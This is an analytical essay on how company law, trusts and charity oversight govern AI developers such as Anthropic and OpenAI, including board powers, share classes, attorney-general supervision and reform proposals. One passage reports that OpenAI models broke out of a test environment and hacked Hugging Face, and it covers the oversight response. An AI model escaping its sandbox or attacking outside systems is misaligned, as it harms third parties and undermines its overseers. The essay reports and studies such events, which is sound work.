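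The public gets no rights. Directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are harmed by the company's conduct. If a PBC's model helped criminals shut down a hospital, the patients could not sue the directors for balancing interests badly, even though the Code required the directors to consider theirs.

A public purpose in the charter might give the public information about how the company pursues it. At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement covering the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. But the statement need not be public, and two years is a long time for a company that releases several models a year. The board also picks both the objectives and the standards. In *Anthropic promises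 to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts similarly complained to the Associated Press that Anthropic's own arrangements leave the company wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society.

The Code lets founders write a stricter charter that requires the company to issue statements more often, publish them, and meet an outside standard or obtain periodic certification. The charter can also make a failure to balance the required interests count as bad faith, which would expose directors to damages. Someone drafting a charter for a safety-minded developer should probably spend more time on these options than on the wording of the mission.

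### Who can sue, and how much stock they need

Only stockholders who own enough stock can enforce the balancing duty. Section 367 sets the minimum at 2% of the outstanding shares, which several plaintiffs can reach together. For a company listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

For a company as large as Anthropic, the listing cut the minimum stake by a factor of about 15,000. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of the company would be worth about $30 billion. Even a co-founder, with some 240 million shares, owns less than that. At the offer price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026), $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. In the offering alone, Anthropic and a few existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares, enough for more than 46,000 such stakes.

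This has an odd consequence. Before the listing, hardly anyone outside the company's largest backers could have taken its directors to court over their mission. Now an ordinary pension fund can, and so can a charity that worries about AI and has $2 million to spare. (OpenAI's stock is not listed, so a plaintiff there would still need 2%.)

The low threshold helps less than it might. It is measured at the market price on the day of the suit, so if a disaster halved the price to $41.50, the plaintiffs would need about 48,200 shares. The usual rules on derivative suits also apply, so a charity would have to own its stake before the decision it objected to. A hedge fund that thinks the directors care too much about safety could sue under the same threshold, because directors must also balance stockholders' financial interests. Courts would judge the directors by the same forgiving standard in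 either suit, so both plaintiffs would probably lose.

### What the form changes in a takeover

The form makes the most practical difference in a sale of the company. Gadinis told the Associated Press that Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter shows how profit and the public good can conflict.

Twitter was an ordinary Delaware corporation. In April 2022 Musk offered $54.20 a share in cash, or about $44 billion. The board first adopted a poison pill, which makes it prohibitively expensive to buy a large stake without the board's consent, and then agreed to sell. After technology stocks fell, Musk tried to withdraw in July, and the directors sued to make him complete the purchase. He did so in October and dismissed about half the staff within days.

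Many people thought that Musk's ownership of Twitter would be bad for public debate, but Delaware law gave the directors little room to act on that concern. Under the Revlon rule, from a 1986 case, a board that has decided to sell control for cash must seek the best price reasonably available to its stockholders. By the summer, $54.20 a share was far more than anyone else would have paid, so suing to enforce the deal was good for the stockholders, regardless of its effect on Twitter's users.

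If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors would have had a duty to weigh those users' interests too. They could have refused the highest bid, or taken a lower one from a buyer they trusted more, without having to pretend that stockholders would gain. They could also have sold to Musk. The Code protects either choice as long as the directors are informed and free of conflicts, and few boards would probably turn down $44 billion in a falling market.

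The difference is also limited, because an ordinary board that has not put the company up for sale can already reject a bidder by arguing that the company is worth more in the long run. The board of a public benefit corporation can also keep considering factors other than price once a sale has begun. That could matter a great deal for an AI developer, because the buyer acquires its models and may disagree about how much testing they need.

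### Permission without obligation

Critics object that the PBC form permits safety without requiring it. The duty to balance is technically mandatory, since under the Code, the board "shall" manage the company in that way. But almost any outcome satisfies the duty, nobody outside the company can enforce it, and directors are rarely held liable for breaching it. Anthropic conceded the point in 2023 when it explained why it wanted more than a PBC. It wrote that the form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone except stockholders, or give them a reason to put the public first.

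Supporters reply that permission is worth having when investors press for profit. The Craigslist founders lost in court because they openly put their site's culture ahead of its value to stockholders. They could have argued the same defence much more strongly if Craigslist had been a PBC with that culture as its public benefit. A director who resists an investor's demand to ship a model can point to the charter, and the investor has little ground for complaint because they bought stock in a company that announced its purpose in its charter and prospectus. Google's 2004 prospectus also included the promise "Don't Be Evil", but the Associated Press notes that the motto did not bind anyone.

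The reply works only for directors who already want to be careful, and in an ordinary PBC the investors elect the directors. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly". At that point, a board chosen by investors may spend their money on safety but has strong reasons not to.

A company can also abandon PBC status more easily than it once could. Under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), a company needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a PBC or to stop being one. The legislature repealed those requirements in 2020. A simple majority is now enough once the board has proposed the change, unless the charter requires more. So founders who want the purpose to outlast them have to protect it themselves and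 find somebody other than investors to choose the board.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Stockholders elect a company's directors, so Anthropic's solution was to create what it called a different kind of stockholder. In 2023 it gave the Trust a special class of stock with the power to elect some of its directors. The trustees must use that power to see that Anthropic responsibly balances stockholders' interests with its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic expected the trustees to take part only in rare, extreme decisions, such as whether management was evaluating a model properly for catastrophic risks or rushing to be first to market.

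Many descriptions of the Trust are out of date. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the Trust, describes a board of five, with the Trust eventually choosing three. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust fills four.

A trust entitled to elect most of a board can still lack a majority if one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) matches the company's directors to the seats in the charter that was in force on October 7, 2026. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and an investors' representative. The Trust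 had therefore elected only half the directors, and under that charter the chief executive broke ties. The Trust went about five months without the majority it was entitled to because it had not filled the empty seat.

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission but could also raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

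Of the original five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. The original group included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, but nobody in the 2026 group had a comparable background. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That seems fair, although a former central banker may be better than most alignment researchers at standing up to a chief executive.

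### Who has the votes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock, which separate money from votes almost completely.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total while Class F exists | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
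| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Stockholders decide most matters by general vote, including who fills the three board seats that the Trust does not control. The founders win every such vote as long as they agree among themselves, and Class A holders then cannot affect the result "regardless of how they vote", according to the prospectus. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other stockholders would decide the result.

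The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the plan to give Anthropic's leaders extra voting power, which they had never had before, was meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, so without the extra votes they would have lost much of their influence over time. Lichtenberg calculates that with those votes they could give away 98% and keep control.

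That insulation makes the PBC's permission much more useful. An activist investor cannot replace the founders' three directors, and a hostile bidder cannot buy a majority of the votes at any price. But it protects the founders whatever their view of safety. If they came to favour speed, the same share would protect them from stockholders who wanted caution.

The Trust is the only body that could then outvote them, and it can act only indirectly. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They advise and choose directors. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the four directors they had elected, or replace them, and the board majority would then have to order the chief executive to stop it or dismiss him. This could take days or weeks,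 and the trustees would first have to know about the problem.

Some of the board's internal arrangements also favour the founders. Because the Trust elects most of the directors, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and need not have an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. However, the board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the Trust.

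The balance shifts toward the Trust when the founders leave. The Class F share expires after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, with only about a third up for election each year, which slows any attempt to take over the board. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point. But most of the founders are in mid-career, and the decisions that worry people most may well come before they retire.

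### Who can overrule the Trust

When Anthropic announced the Trust, it called the arrangement an experiment and included ways to change it. It expected the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders to agree on most changes. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. The company did not give the percentages.

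That omission prompted the post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. The worry was reasonable at the time. If a few large investors could abolish the Trust, the trustees would hesitate to upset them, even if the investors never used that power.

The 2026 documents change who poses a threat to the Trust. In the charter in force that October, loops found no way for other stockholders to override the Trust. Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes, so loops inferred that any override had to be in the Trust's governing agreement. Mowshowitz reads the later prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E stock exists for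 votes on specified protections of this sort. Outside investors have most of the money at stake, but they no longer look able to remove the Trust unless the founders agree.

Compared with the 2023 design, this protects better against investors but less well against management. Suppose the trustees install directors who halt a model, and the founders think the halt is a mistake. The founders already have their own votes, so the outcome depends on how the staff vote. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, and they might side with the trustees. But they also work for the founders, own stock in the company and have often spent months on the model in question. At OpenAI in 2023, employees helped to reverse the board's dismissal of the chief executive within days. An employee vote is a real check on founders acting alone, but the trustees could not count on winning it.

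Very few people can sue the trustees, and members of the public are not among them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the Trust's designers as saying that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough percentage of the equity for long enough. Someone with $2 million of stock can sue Anthropic's directors for balancing competing interests badly, but may own far too little to sue the trustees for failing to make the directors do better. The company's right to sue is also awkward, because the board would have to authorize the suit, and the trustees choose most of its members.

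### What was still secret when Anthropic filed

The trust agreement and a voting agreement would settle much of this. The trust agreement contains the rules for choosing trustees, suing them and changing the Trust. The Trust also appears to be a party to the voting agreement, which might commit it to electing certain directors. Neither document was public on October 7, 2026, when loops called on Anthropic to release both, and the Trust is not required to make public filings of its own.

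The secrecy has led to conflicting accounts. Four days before the prospectus came out, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, described the Trust as able to block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. The charter that loops read gave the Trust only advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. After receiving notice, the trustees could try to stop a transfer through the directors they elect, but they could not block it themselves as they could with a veto.

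The voting agreement may matter even more. The trustees' four seats give them little power if the agreement commits them to accept founder-approved nominees. If they are free to choose, Anthropic has a stronger check on its founders than Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX have on theirs.

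## The case for control by a charity: OpenAI

Supporters of the third position think control by a charity is worth more than a private trust or a purpose in a charter, because a state official can take a charity's directors to court for neglecting its purpose. Members of the public cannot sue Anthropic's trustees, however badly the trustees choose directors. OpenAI is controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, so the Foundation's directors can be taken to court in this way.

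### What charity law adds

A nonprofit corporation has a charter and a board like any other corporation, but no shareholders. It can pay salaries, but it cannot distribute profits to the people who control it. Its directors owe their duties of care and loyalty to the charitable purpose. If a charity exists to prevent harm to outsiders, its directors can spend money on that without having to explain how shareholders gain.

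The law makes the state attorney general responsible for enforcing these duties, because a charity's beneficiaries are usually too large and vague a group to do it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general as representing a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California has a similar statute, which also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets there. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it.

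| | Ordinary corporation | PBC | Charity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What directors must serve | The company and its stockholders | A balance of stockholders, people affected and a named benefit | The charitable purpose |
| Who can sue the directors | The company, or a stockholder for it | The company, or stockholders with a large enough stake | The charity itself, or the attorney general |
| Who receives the profits | Stockholders | Stockholders | Nobody; they stay with the purpose |

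An attorney general avoids the main obstacles to a shareholder derivative suit. She does not have to own stock or ask the board to act first. She can demand documents before suing, and she can go to court before anyone is harmed, because diverting a charity from its purpose is itself a legal wrong. She can also use the threat of a suit to negotiate terms that no court would have ordered. No other part of existing company law gives a public official a comparable role in enforcing directors' duties.

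An attorney general's authority over a charity does not let her run it. Courts generally apply the business judgment rule to a charity's directors, as they do to a company's, so an attorney general who merely thinks that the board misjudged a model's risks would probably lose in court.

### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. It relied on donations. A charity cannot sell shares, and within a few years OpenAI wanted far more computing power than donors would pay for.

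In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a for-profit arm with a cap on returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the arm, and in 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

OpenAI's next plan would have removed the nonprofit from oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. By the time OpenAI (2025) assured him in a letter that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations, it had already agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Jennings's office credits this change to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. That is her office's own account, but it is hard to think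 of a shareholder suit that has changed an AI developer's plans as much.

In the conversion, completed on October 28, 2025, the business became a PBC and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation held about 26% of the PBC, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors held the rest. By December 2026 the Foundation was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

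In exchange, the charity lost the cap on investors' returns. If OpenAI became enormously profitable, the 2019 arrangement could have sent most of the gains to the nonprofit. About three-quarters would now go to other shareholders, without limit. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and advocates who had opposed the conversion, called the outcome "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the first plan.

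### What the attorneys general obtained

The terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a six-page agreement both sides signed the day before the conversion. Delaware obtained nearly the same terms in a separate statement.

The Foundation chooses the directors of the business through a special class of stock, Class N. While the Foundation holds that stock, the business also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, to sell itself or its main assets, or (with an exception for some Class B stock) to create other shares that carry votes for directors. Investors therefore cannot take control by buying shares. But the Foundation's board may decide to give up the Class N stock, so the arrangement protects the charity less well from its own directors than from investors.

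Under the most unusual term in the charter of OpenAI's business, the board must consider only the mission when deciding "safety and security issues", and may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Suppose a new model gives amateurs too much help with dangerous biology, and fixing it would take three months and cost $5 billion in sales (invented figures). The PBC statute would let the directors take the lost sales into account, but OpenAI's charter forbids it.

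No other large developer has anything so strict on paper, but in practice a lot depends on who decides what counts as a safety issue. Not For Private Gain (2026) criticizes OpenAI for never publishing its interpretation of the phrase. If directors treated the same three months as a question of product timing, they could go back to balancing competing interests.

The mission could also lead a board to rush out a model if it sincerely thinks its rivals are more reckless. But in its 2018 statement of principles, confusingly also called the OpenAI Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The memorandum requires the business to publish this statement and use its principles, but OpenAI has said little about how it would carry out the promise.

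### The committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the business's board. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release". It can do so even if a model is within the company's own risk thresholds, so management cannot reject those measures by citing the Preparedness Framework. A contract between the Foundation and the business must also give the committee an effective right of approval over safety-related actions. OpenAI had to send this contract to Bonta but has not made it public.

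Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The chair is not allowed to be a director of the business, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

Kolter testified in court in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that charitable control affects what OpenAI does. It also partly answers Weissman, a critic who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Still, OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or at what cost. Kolter's testimony is consistent with a two-day delay to finish some tests or a two-month delay during which a rival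 took the market. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee has not yet asked for anything expensive.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

At OpenAI, the charity's board is supposed to check the business, but most of its directors also sit on the business's board. The memorandum required only that, within a year, one director besides Kolter serve on the Foundation's board and not the company's. OpenAI met this condition on September 9, 2026, by appointing Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. That made two such directors out of 11, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year.

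The other nine directors sit on both boards, so they have to supervise themselves. If they approve a risky plan as directors of the business, they are unlikely to condemn it as directors of the charity. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on the duties of each role, given by the business's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that the overlap matters least on safety and security, where the danger is greatest, because both boards have to follow the mission on those issues and a director who sits on both has no conflicting duty. That is legally correct, and it is a real advantage over an ordinary PBC. But a director who spends most meetings on revenue, computing contracts and competitors may come to judge a delay by its effect on the business, whatever the charter requires. The memorandum also calls for a majority of independent directors in the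 business, but lets the board of the business judge who is independent. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

### Notice to the states and remedies for breach

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the business, a material cut in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days start only when the notice is complete. Attorney General Bonta can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. He cannot veto it, so to stop it he would have to persuade OpenAI or a judge within the notice period.

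OpenAI must also notify him before it materially changes the safety committee's powers, though the memorandum sets no notice period. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the business must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The Delaware PBC statute requires only a statement to stockholders every two years.

The agreement is weakest on remedies, since it sets no fine or automatic consequence for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where Bonta could presumably ask a judge to order OpenAI to keep its promises. For anything stronger, he would need to use his general powers over charities, which the agreement reserves. Those powers allow an attorney general to ask a court to remove a charity's directors or recover assets they have misused.

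Bonta could also try to reopen the deal. He agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to revisit the agreement because of evidence from a trial then under way, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The condition gives that request some legal basis. But investors have put enormous sums into the new company, so a judge would probably hesitate to undo the deal.

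### Musk v. OpenAI

The trial arose from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million, left its board in 2018 and later started xAI, a competitor. He filed the suit, Musk v. Altman, in federal court in California in August 2024. His main claim was that Altman and others had breached a charitable trust by taking donations for a charitable purpose and using them to build a business for private gain. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped.

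A judge decides claims of this kind but may ask a jury for advice. On May 18, 2026, the advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. OpenAI had announced its capped-profit arm more than five years before he filed.

The case therefore ended without a ruling on the questions that matter most for charitable control: whether Musk's gifts created a trust with enforceable limits, whether the changes of 2019 or 2025 broke those limits, and what a judge could do about it so many years later. No court will answer them in this case unless an appeal revives Musk's claims. The attorneys general have not answered them either, because they settled their objections by negotiation. Nobody knows what terms the memorandum would have contained if OpenAI had expected to lose in court, or if Bonta and Jennings had expected to win.

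Musk's delay does not count against the attorneys general, who were not parties to his suit. California's charity statute gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue over a charity's assets, so in principle Bonta or a successor could still challenge some of what happened in 2019. A donor's suit is a poor substitute for a public one. Musk had a rival company to promote, and OpenAI could question his motives in a way it could not question a state's. Even so, his suit produced Kolter's sworn testimony about the committee, which the official arrangements had not made public.

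### Two officials and what they can see

If charitable control works only when an attorney general is watching, it depends on how much attention the two offices can spare. Bonta's investigation and negotiations took a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). They concerned a single transaction, which OpenAI could not comfortably complete without his consent. Supervising a developer's safety decisions, by contrast, never ends and requires technical staff, and the company makes many of those decisions before outsiders know there is anything to decide. The Foundation pays for Bonta's experts only when they review changes that require 21 days' notice, so he would have to find other money to examine a dangerous model.

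Voters elect both officials, and California has a large stake in OpenAI's growth. The memorandum's opening pages praise the company for providing thousands of jobs and contributing more than $1 billion a year to the state's economy. Its first numbered term keeps both headquarters in California. An attorney general who halted OpenAI's main product could expect complaints from workers, investors and the state treasury.

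The arrangement faced a hard test in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. The models crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were behind the Hugging Face attack.

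The safety committee had the authority to intervene, since its powers cover the development of models as well as their release. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them monitor the business. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the business "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so it would be unfair to read this as a full statement of the Foundation's role, but it is still an odd description of a body whose committee can stop the company's products.

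Both states did respond. California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that Delaware had served its own subpoena by early November. On November 15, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

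This is good evidence that the officials are willing to act against OpenAI, but weaker evidence for charitable control, because attorneys general enforce many laws besides charity law and often investigate ordinary companies. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that several states had already subpoenaed OpenAI in June. The quarterly meetings and the memorandum may have helped Bonta understand the company, but they did not prevent the incident.

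### Only one developer began as a charity

Bonta and Jennings had this power over OpenAI only because its founders chose a nonprofit in 2015. Charity law lets an attorney general hold a charity to its purpose, but not require a developer to become a charity. The two attorneys general have no similar power over Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI, and Anthropic's Trust is not a charity under their supervision. New founders who have watched OpenAI negotiate with two states for a year, and then defend itself against a donor in court, have good reason to start with an ordinary company.

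Supporters can reasonably answer that control over one of the leading developers is still worth having, and that other companies could copy the structure if it worked. Investors have shown that they will tolerate it. But a committee at OpenAI can delay only OpenAI's models, and the more cautious the Foundation is, the more business OpenAI may lose to companies that no charity controls.

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and doubts that their structures make much difference. She argues that all three need vast amounts of capital and end up resolving conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. Kolter's two delays are a possible counterexample, though they would be a much better one if OpenAI published how much money they cost.

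### The planned share sale

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain said the offering was reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner. Bracy wants the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share sales, to examine the Foundation's special stock before the offering.

A listing need not weaken the Foundation's legal control, because the business cannot give new shareholders a general right to vote on directors unless the Foundation agrees. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's right of approval will survive the listing. The committee's right rests on a contract that outsiders have never seen.

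The sale would, however, make the financial loss from a safety decision publicly visible. If the committee halted a model and OpenAI's shares fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $17 billion, based on its current wealth. Under the charter, directors of the business must ignore stockholders' interests on questions of safety, including the Foundation's interests as a stockholder. But the Foundation spends its money on curing diseases and preparing society for AI, and its directors could sincerely persuade themselves that $17 billion of such grants would do humanity more good than another month of testing.

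## The case for a special company law for AI developers

A committee can halt OpenAI's releases because the company happened to start as a charity and two attorneys general bargained with it for more than a year. Supporters of the fourth position want legislatures to require similar arrangements at every advanced AI developer. They agree with Gadinis that company law is the right instrument, but think legislatures must rewrite it for this industry.

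A Delaware ruling from July 2026 helps the case for a special company law. *Berkeley Law professor* (Gadinis, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's prospectus, quotes the Court of Chancery's decision in Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park. The court held that directors of a traditional corporation must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while directors of a public benefit corporation must balance that wealth against other interests. Alphabet and Meta are traditional corporations, so their boards have to justify any delay to a dangerous model by how the delay benefits stockholders.

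### Why directors' duties might suit AI

A rule about AI models has to describe the models, and the description may be out of date within a year. Duties of care and good faith stay current longer because courts apply them to whatever situation the directors faced. Brand (2024), in *Directors’ duties and AI regulation*, argues that directors' duties already partly regulate AI. They are broad, widely accepted norms that judges can adapt to new facts and changing social attitudes. Judges also have long experience of working backwards from a bad outcome to an opaque decision, and of dealing with a legal person that has no body. Brand thinks both skills could be useful for AI regulation more widely.

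Courts apply these duties after something has gone wrong, and the business judgment rule gives directors little reason to fear them beforehand. Most reformers therefore want to add measures that take effect before a release.

### Kruszewska's programme for Britain

Ewa Kruszewska, of Essex Law School, has proposed the broadest British programme of reform. The UK government had begun consulting on whether the AI industry needed its own corporate governance rules, and in *AI for ALL* she argues that reform should go further than the measures the government was considering. She believes Britain's principles for AI overlook how much a company's governance shapes its conduct, and she wants to re-examine four sets of rules.

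Kruszewska starts with section 172 of the Companies Act. She thinks its focus on shareholders may make AI's problems worse by favouring short-term profit. An AI company's effects on society are likely to be far larger than an ordinary company's, so she wants its directors to look beyond financial returns.

The UK Corporate Governance Code applies to companies in the main London listing category, which must follow it or explain publicly why they have not. A version for AI developers could recommend a safety committee or directors with technical knowledge, but a company could decline to follow these recommendations as long as it published an explanation.

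Once a takeover bid looks imminent, Rule 21 of the UK Takeover Code bars directors from obstructing it without shareholders' approval, for instance by issuing new shares to a friendly investor or selling the most valuable assets. Twitter's board could not have adopted its poison pill under this rule without that approval. Directors who expect a bidder to cut safety testing can say so publicly, but the shareholders decide, and most of them will focus on the price. Relaxing the rule for AI developers would let directors resist a bid on safety grounds, but it would also let them resist to save their own jobs, which is the main thing the rule is meant to prevent.

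Kruszewska ends with merger control. British ministers can intervene in a merger on a few public-interest grounds, such as media plurality and the stability of the financial system. She considers extending this test to AI, mainly because she expects mergers to concentrate power in a handful of companies. A separate 2021 law already lets ministers block the purchase of an AI company on national security grounds, so the extension would matter for deals that threaten safety or competition but not national security.

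The programme has a large gap. Google DeepMind, the best-known AI developer in Britain, is a subsidiary of Alphabet and has no shares listed in London. The Governance Code and Rule 21 therefore don't apply to it. Section 172 does, but it requires the company's British directors to promote its success for the benefit of a shareholder that is part of the Alphabet group. A wider section 172 would give those directors a reason to object to a dangerous project, but Alphabet could replace them if they did object.

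### The bill to widen section 172

In October 2024, the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley presented the Company Directors (Duties) Bill to Parliament, which would make part of this change for all companies. Butler and Briggs (2026), in *Private Member's Bill seeks to broaden company directors' duties*, explain that directors would have to promote the company's success for the benefit of the environment and employees as well as shareholders. The bill defines the environment to include the social environment, which Butler and Briggs read as roughly the interests of society in general. An AI developer's directors would presumably have to consider a model's harm to the public as part of the social environment.

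The bill has almost certainly failed. The House of Commons adjourned the bill's second reading on July 4, 2025, after a brief discussion, according to ISS Governance's *UK Private Member's Bill Challenges Traditional Shareholder Primacy* (2025). In the debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Company Directors (Duties) Bill*, Justin Madders, then a business minister, said that the government could not support the bill but wanted to keep talking to Wrigley. The second reading was due to resume on February 27, 2026. Two months later, the official record, UK Parliament's *Company Directors (Duties) Bill* (2025), still listed the original text as the current version. Private members' bills lapse when their session ends, and this one belonged to the 2024–26 session, so somebody would have to introduce it again.

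Its wording lists three beneficiaries without ranking them, so if a release would please shareholders and employees but endanger the public, directors could defend either releasing or withholding it. Butler and Briggs expect that such a law would bring more claims against directors and require them to make highly subjective judgments. But the claims they describe come from shareholders, companies and regulators, so members of the public would still have no obvious way to enforce a duty meant partly for their benefit.

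### A separate technical board

American proposals concentrate more on who makes the decision. Carter's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a new class of Delaware company, the Artificial Intelligence Corporation. (A Delaware committee's 2026 plan for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" is unrelated and would loosen the rules for businesses run by AI agents.) Carter thinks both ordinary companies and hybrids such as OpenAI's have failed because their boards cannot hold management to account, the few investors who can supply enough capital gain too much power, and nobody can enforce a safety promise once it becomes expensive. He considers Anthropic's Trust a worthwhile innovation but too weak for the pressure it faces, because it is voluntary.

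His model is the German public company, which has two boards. A management board runs the business. A supervisory board appoints the managers, can dismiss them for good cause and must approve certain major transactions. Nobody may sit on both boards. At OpenAI, by contrast, nine people sit on the boards of both the charity and the business it is supposed to check.

Carter proposes that AI developers have a management board and a technical oversight board, each with defined powers. He would also write their safety obligations into the statute and require development gates, which are points that an AI system may not pass without clearance. If the law set one gate before a large training run and another before public release, a chief executive would need the technical board's approval before releasing a system, and could not avoid this by leaving the subject off the agenda.

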